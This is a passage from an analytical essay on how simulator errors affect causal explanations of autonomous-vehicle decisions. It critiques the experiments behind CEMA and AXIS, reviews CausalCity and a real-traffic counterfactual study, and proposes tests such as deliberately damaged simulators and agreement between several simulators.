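The error allowance $\varepsilon$ also has to cover every part of the simulator. If the physics is off by $\varepsilon_T$ and the policy of vehicle $i$ by $\varepsilon_i$, the whole step may be off by $\varepsilon_T + \sum_i \varepsilon_i$. With exact physics and five equally well-modelled vehicles, a total of 0.001 leaves 0.0002 for each. Using the ego's real planner removes one term from the sum.

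A model with longer steps takes fewer of them, but each step can have a larger error. SMART simulates five seconds in ten half-second steps, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would limit the error to 0.1. But each of these steps covers ten of the shorter ones, so its error may be ten times as large.

The bound also requires the simulator to be accurate in the situations that the intervention creates, which a good realism score doesn't establish.

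For continuous positions, total variation is often far too strict. If the simulated vehicle 0 always ends up exactly one millimetre ahead of the real one, the two distributions don't overlap and $\varepsilon$ is 1, even though a millimetre wouldn't change any explanation. Measuring the error in choices of macro action is more useful. If five vehicles each make two such choices in five seconds, and each choice is off by 0.01, the error in the outcome is at most 0.1. This bound assumes that the physics is right and that the errors in position are too small to affect later choices.

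Even then, small errors are hard to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driver brakes without reason in fewer than 1 in 1,000 steps, you need about 3,000 independent observations of similar situations in which the driver never does so.

### When a ranking survives a wrong simulator

An explanation often only needs to rank causes correctly, and the ranking can be right even when every probability is wrong. Suppose vehicle 1's braking actually raises the probability of a lane change by 0.8, and a slow lorry further ahead raises it by 0.3. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, each estimated effect may be wrong by up to 0.2, so in the worst case the estimates are 0.6 for braking and 0.5 for the lorry, which is still the right order. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.002, each may be wrong by up to 0.4. The worst case is then 0.4 for braking and 0.7 for the lorry, so the bound no longer guarantees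 the order.

The ranking of causes may still be right, because many errors affect all causes alike. If the simulated vehicle 0 ignores its surroundings in a fifth of the rollouts, both effects shrink by a fifth, to 0.64 and 0.24, and braking still ranks first.

An error that affects only one cause is more dangerous. Suppose the simulated vehicle 0 responds correctly to the lorry but responds to braking only when it is very close to vehicle 1. The effect of braking might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the lorry would become the main cause. If the real effects were closer together, at 0.35 and 0.30, even a small error in either could reverse their order.

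CEMA's regression weights have another weakness because they depend on log-odds, which are very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the simulator estimates a probability as 0.05 instead of 0.01, the error is only 0.04, but the log-odds change by about 1.65.

Random variation between rollouts adds to these errors. If vehicle 1 brakes in 50 of 100 rollouts, and vehicle 0 changes lanes in about 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, the estimated effect of braking on the probability of a lane change is 0.8, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.12. Running 10,000 rollouts would shrink the margin to about 0.012 but would not reduce errors in the simulator.

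### CEMA's experiments

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes that Albrecht and colleagues used to test IGP2. One is the lane change. In the other three, the ego turns right at a junction, enters a roundabout, or merges into a queue of cars, each time sooner than a cautious driver might, because it has inferred what another driver intends. At the roundabout, the ego sees a car move to the outer lane, infers that it will leave at the next exit, and enters without waiting.

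CEMA answered questions about these scenes in five simulated conversations, and its answers agreed with the expert explanations that Albrecht and colleagues had written for the same scenes. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few hand-picked cases, and the answers were not checked against reruns with the supposed cause removed.

CEMA was tested with between 5 and 100 rollouts, and the test was repeated 50 times at each sample size. It identified the right causes even with few rollouts, and more rollouts made the weights clearer. These results concern only sampling error, because all the rollouts came from the same simulator.

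Gyevnar and colleagues then made the predictions for other vehicles worse by raising the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to 31.62, with 50 rollouts at each value. If one of three possible trajectories has a probability of 0.9, the highest setting lowers it to 0.34, so the simulator picks almost evenly among the three. The weights hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that CEMA is robust to the accuracy of the probabilistic model.

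That conclusion is too broad. Smoothing changes how often another vehicle pursues each goal and trajectory on IGP2's list, but doesn't add new ones. The cars brake as well as before, and the ego still plans with IGP2. The test therefore covers uncertainty about the other drivers' intentions, but not wrong physics, missing reactions or behaviour that isn't on the list. Those are the errors most likely to affect one cause and not another.

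In another test, they used the 20-vehicle version of the lane-change scene, with its 180 features, and added vehicles to the junction and the merge until each had 16. The roundabout had room for only four or five. CEMA still found the same main causes. They placed the extra vehicles so that the ego took the same actions as before, so the test shows that the regression can ignore vehicles that don't affect the ego's actions, but not that a simulator remains accurate in heavy traffic, where the drivers affect each other.

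The user study provides little evidence about whether CEMA's explanations are correct. The 200 participants watched short animations of the scenes and rated explanations on a five-point scale. They rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as good explanations that other people had written. Trust in self-driving cars was also slightly higher, by 0.11 points, among participants who had already seen explanations. But someone who has watched a few seconds of driving can judge only whether an explanation sounds right. In the earlier wet-road example, the wrong explanation might sound just as convincing as the right one.

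### AXIS's experiments

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. In five scenes everyone drives sensibly, in two another driver behaves irrationally, and in three a vehicle is hidden from the ego vehicle. They asked up to three questions about each scene, and five language models produced explanations with and without the simulator.

Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of humans. It rated how well each explanation matched an expert's account of the causes (perceived correctness) and how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy it seemed (preference). It also used each explanation to pick the ego's goal and next action from four options.

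| Language model | Perceived correctness, 1–5 | Goals predicted correctly | Next actions predicted correctly | Preference, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% | 2.86 → 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% | 2.69 → 3.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% | 2.81 → 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% | 3.19 → 3.15 |
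| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% | 3.33 → 3.37 |

In each cell, the first number is without the simulator and the second is with it. With the simulator, perceived correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but next-action prediction and preference each fell for three. With no explanation, the judge picked the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent. It did slightly worse on both when given DeepSeek-R1's explanations that used the simulator.

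The differences are small for an experiment of this size. All the figures are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's gain in goal prediction, from 59 to 73 per cent, would be three more correct answers. Its gain of 0.23 in perceived correctness is smaller than the standard error of either score.

The way the researchers chose the explanations also favours AXIS. AXIS drafts a new explanation after each round of simulation, and for the table they took the draft that the judge scored best on correctness and preference combined. The comparison without the simulator had no series of drafts to choose from. If five equally good drafts received correctness scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest would on average be nearly 0.5 above the mean, which is as large as most of the gains in the table. Choosing by a combined score weakens this effect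 but doesn't remove it, and a passenger wouldn't benefit from the selection because she has no judge to pick the best draft.

The prediction results are less vulnerable to this problem, because those scores weren't used in the selection. Gyevnár and colleagues also found that drafts from individual rounds could do better than the comparison that had no simulator, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

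DeepSeek-V3 used `remove` and `whatif` less than the other models and had the lowest perceived correctness, which the paper takes as a sign that using the simulator well matters. But DeepSeek-V3 also scored lowest without the simulator, and its gain from the simulator was the second largest of the five models.

AXIS did worst with irrational drivers and hidden vehicles. The language models seemed to assume that everybody follows the rules, and they never proposed an intervention that made a driver behave irrationally. Although the prompt included a warning that hidden vehicles might be present, the models either missed hidden vehicles as causes or treated every vehicle except the ego as hidden. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute these failures to the language models.

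The record of queries supports this, since a simulator can't show the effect of something nobody asks it to simulate. But better queries might not have been enough, because the macro actions don't include swerving or late braking, and the other simulated vehicles follow planners that look for sensible routes. An expert could write the queries for these five scenes to separate the two explanations. If the answers were still wrong, the problem would lie in the simulator.

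### Explaining IGP2 with IGP2

A larger problem with both sets of experiments is that the main assumption about the simulator held almost by construction. CEMA explained decisions that IGP2 had made, and it used IGP2's predictions and planner to simulate the alternatives. AXIS explained drives from a simulator based on IGP2 and ran its queries in that simulator. In both cases, the explanation used the same physics as the "real" drive and mostly the same policies.

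The expert explanations used to judge CEMA share its assumption that drivers act rationally. In the roundabout scene, the experts reason that moving to the outer lane would be irrational unless the driver were about to leave, and IGP2 recognises goals in the same way. If real drivers often changed lanes there for no good reason, IGP2, CEMA and the experts would all make the same mistake.

It is reasonable to test a method first with a nearly perfect simulator, because a method that gives poor explanations under those conditions isn't worth trying with a worse one. But success in such a test is no evidence that the method would work with a simulator whose physics or drivers differ from the real ones.

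One could defend the experiments by arguing that an agent's own planner is the right model of its reasons. This is correct for the ego's reasons, as the earlier example of a planner that wrongly assumes a dry road shows.

However, CEMA's answers go beyond the ego's reasons. When the simulated passenger at the junction asks whether entering without stopping could have caused a collision, CEMA answers, "A collision would not have occurred." She will take this as a fact about the road, but it depends on what IGP2 predicted the other cars would do. An answer limited to the planner's reasons would be that the planner had not predicted a collision. The reply also doesn't help with human drivers, because nobody can run their planners.

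### Damaging the simulator on purpose

The easiest way to test how simulator errors affect explanations is to introduce errors of known size. One could generate drives in the original simulator, explain them using a copy containing those errors, and compare the results with explanations from the original.

| Damage | Explanations most at risk |
|---|---|
| Brakes twice as strong | Those that cite a crash the ego avoided |
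| Reactions half a second late | Those that cite the danger of staying in the lane |
| Other cars replay their recorded paths | Those that depend on somebody giving way |
| A different planner for the other cars | Those that cite another driver's route or intention |

Gradually increasing the errors added to the simulator would show when the main cause in an explanation starts to change. If the main cause stayed the same with brakes up to 30 per cent too strong, for example, engineers would know how accurately to measure grip. The test needs far more scenes than these papers used. Even if no explanation changed in ten scenes chosen at random, explanations could still change in as many as 26 per cent of all scenes, at 95 per cent confidence.

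The same design can test a learned simulator. Researchers could record traffic in a program they control, train a trajectory model on the recordings alone, and run the same `remove` and `whatif` queries on the model and the original program. They would then know how large the model's errors were and how many explanations those errors had made wrong.

### Environments with known causes

*CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) is a driving environment for testing methods that look for causes. It simulates a few city blocks with traffic lights and weather. The user gives each car a starting place and a list of instructions, such as turning left and then merging, and the car handles the steering, braking and stopping at lights.

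In McDuff and colleagues' dataset, some of the cars form leader-follower pairs, and the task is to find the pairs from the cars' movements. They tested two methods on scenes with 4, 8 or 12 cars. Both generally did worse on these scenes than on a toy version where cars move at constant speed and there are no traffic lights. Finding the pairs also became harder as the number of cars grew.

The leader–follower links would be a poor ground truth for evaluating AXIS. Both cars in a pair receive the same instructions, and one starts ahead of the other. If AXIS removed the leader, the follower would presumably make the same turns, because its own instructions include them. AXIS might then correctly conclude that the leader hadn't caused the turns, even though the dataset records a causal link.

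CausalCity can also provide a better answer key, because a user can restart a scene from the same conditions, force one car to act differently at a chosen moment, and see what follows. Researchers could use this to test for some of the problems described earlier. They could hide the traffic lights from a learned simulator and check whether it wrongly makes one car brake because another did. They could also link braking distance to rain and see how a simulator that assumes dry roads explains a wet drive.

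McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes in CausalCity are "a long way from simulating realistic behavior of drivers". Success in CausalCity would therefore show that a method can recover known causes, but not that the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

### Recorded driving

*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) uses 3,396 scenes of real traffic from German motorways. Each scene contains two cars driving one behind the other and a third car in a different lane. The task is to work out that the front car influences the one behind it and that there are no other influences.

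The method first finds the moments when a driver decided to change speed. It then pairs one driver's decision with a later decision by another driver and simulates the scene four times: with both decisions, with only the earlier one, with only the later one, and with neither. Suppose the front car slows from 30 to 25 metres per second, and the car 20 metres behind it then slows too. If only the front car slows, the rear car closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits it about four seconds later. In the other three simulations nobody crashes. The rear driver therefore needed to slow down only because the front driver had, so the method records a causal link between the two decisions.

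The simulator uses simple equations of motion. It deletes certain decisions, and every driver otherwise repeats her recorded changes of speed without reacting to anything. This lack of reaction would ruin an AXIS query, but it is useful here because a crash in the simulation shows that a reaction was necessary.

The best version reached an F1 score of 0.649, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that are found. The best statistical method, which used patterns in the recorded speeds, scored about 0.2 lower. Even a crude simulator can therefore add information about causes, which supports the idea that some causal conclusions hold despite large simulation errors.

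A score of 0.649 still means many mistakes, and some may not come from the simulator. The program that detects decisions can miss one. The answers counted as correct are also assumptions, because Howard and Kunze inferred them from the cars' positions and speeds without asking the drivers. A driver may well have reacted to a car in the next lane.

The version that judged decisions by a hand-written reward, based on speed, collisions and the time to a possible collision, reached only 0.514. Goal-based explanations of human drivers may also do poorly, because somebody has to guess the drivers' rewards. The version that checks only for crashes can't explain a lane change made to save time, because staying in the lane would not have caused a crash.

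### Real interventions

Recordings can't show directly what would have happened if the front car had kept its speed. On a closed track, researchers could make the front car brake in a randomly chosen half of the runs and count how often the driver behind changes lanes. They would keep these results out of the simulator's training data and use the simulator to predict them.

If the driver changes lanes in about 90 per cent of the runs with braking and 10 per cent of those without, 72 runs of each kind would measure the difference of 80 percentage points to within about 10 points. A simulator that gave a difference of 50 points would clearly fail. The comparison should include both percentages as well as the difference, because a simulator can get the difference right and both percentages wrong. People may also be more alert on a test track than on the way to work, so trials that vary the gaps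 a company's cars keep on public roads would also be useful. Both kinds of trial check only averages, not what a particular driver would have done on one occasion.

### Agreement between simulators

When there are no experimental results for a scene, agreement between different simulators is some evidence that their answer is right, provided that they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose three simulators each have an 80 per cent chance of finding the right main cause, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all fail in the same cases, for example because all three assume dry roads, they always agree and are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

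The simulators should therefore differ in their most doubtful parts. Comparing three separately trained copies of SMART would reveal effects of chance in training, but all three would share the same gaps in the recorded data. A learned model and a planner have less in common, but if both use the same braking equations, those should be varied too. It also helps to test a case with a known answer. Removing a parked car far from the road should change almost nothing, but some learned models fail this test.

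### Reporting uncertainty with the explanation

An explanation could include the evidence behind it. As well as saying that vehicle 1's braking caused the lane change, the program could add that the car changed lanes in 46 of 50 simulations with the braking and 5 of 50 without it, and that two other driver models gave similar results. An engineer or accident investigator would want these numbers and the range of effects across the simulators. A sampling margin alone would be misleading, because it narrows as rollouts are added even if the simulator is wrong.

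Most passengers would prefer a sentence. If braking ranks as the most important factor in every simulator, the sentence can be definite. If braking ranks first in one simulator and the lorry in another, the sentence should mention both or state that it is unclear which mattered more.

Any stated confidence should be tested. In an environment where forced reruns reveal the right answer, one can count how many of the explanations that the program gave with 90 per cent confidence were correct. If only 60 per cent were, the program is overconfident. The test environment must contain the kinds of error expected on the road, because a program tested only with a perfect simulator would learn to state confidence levels that are far too high.
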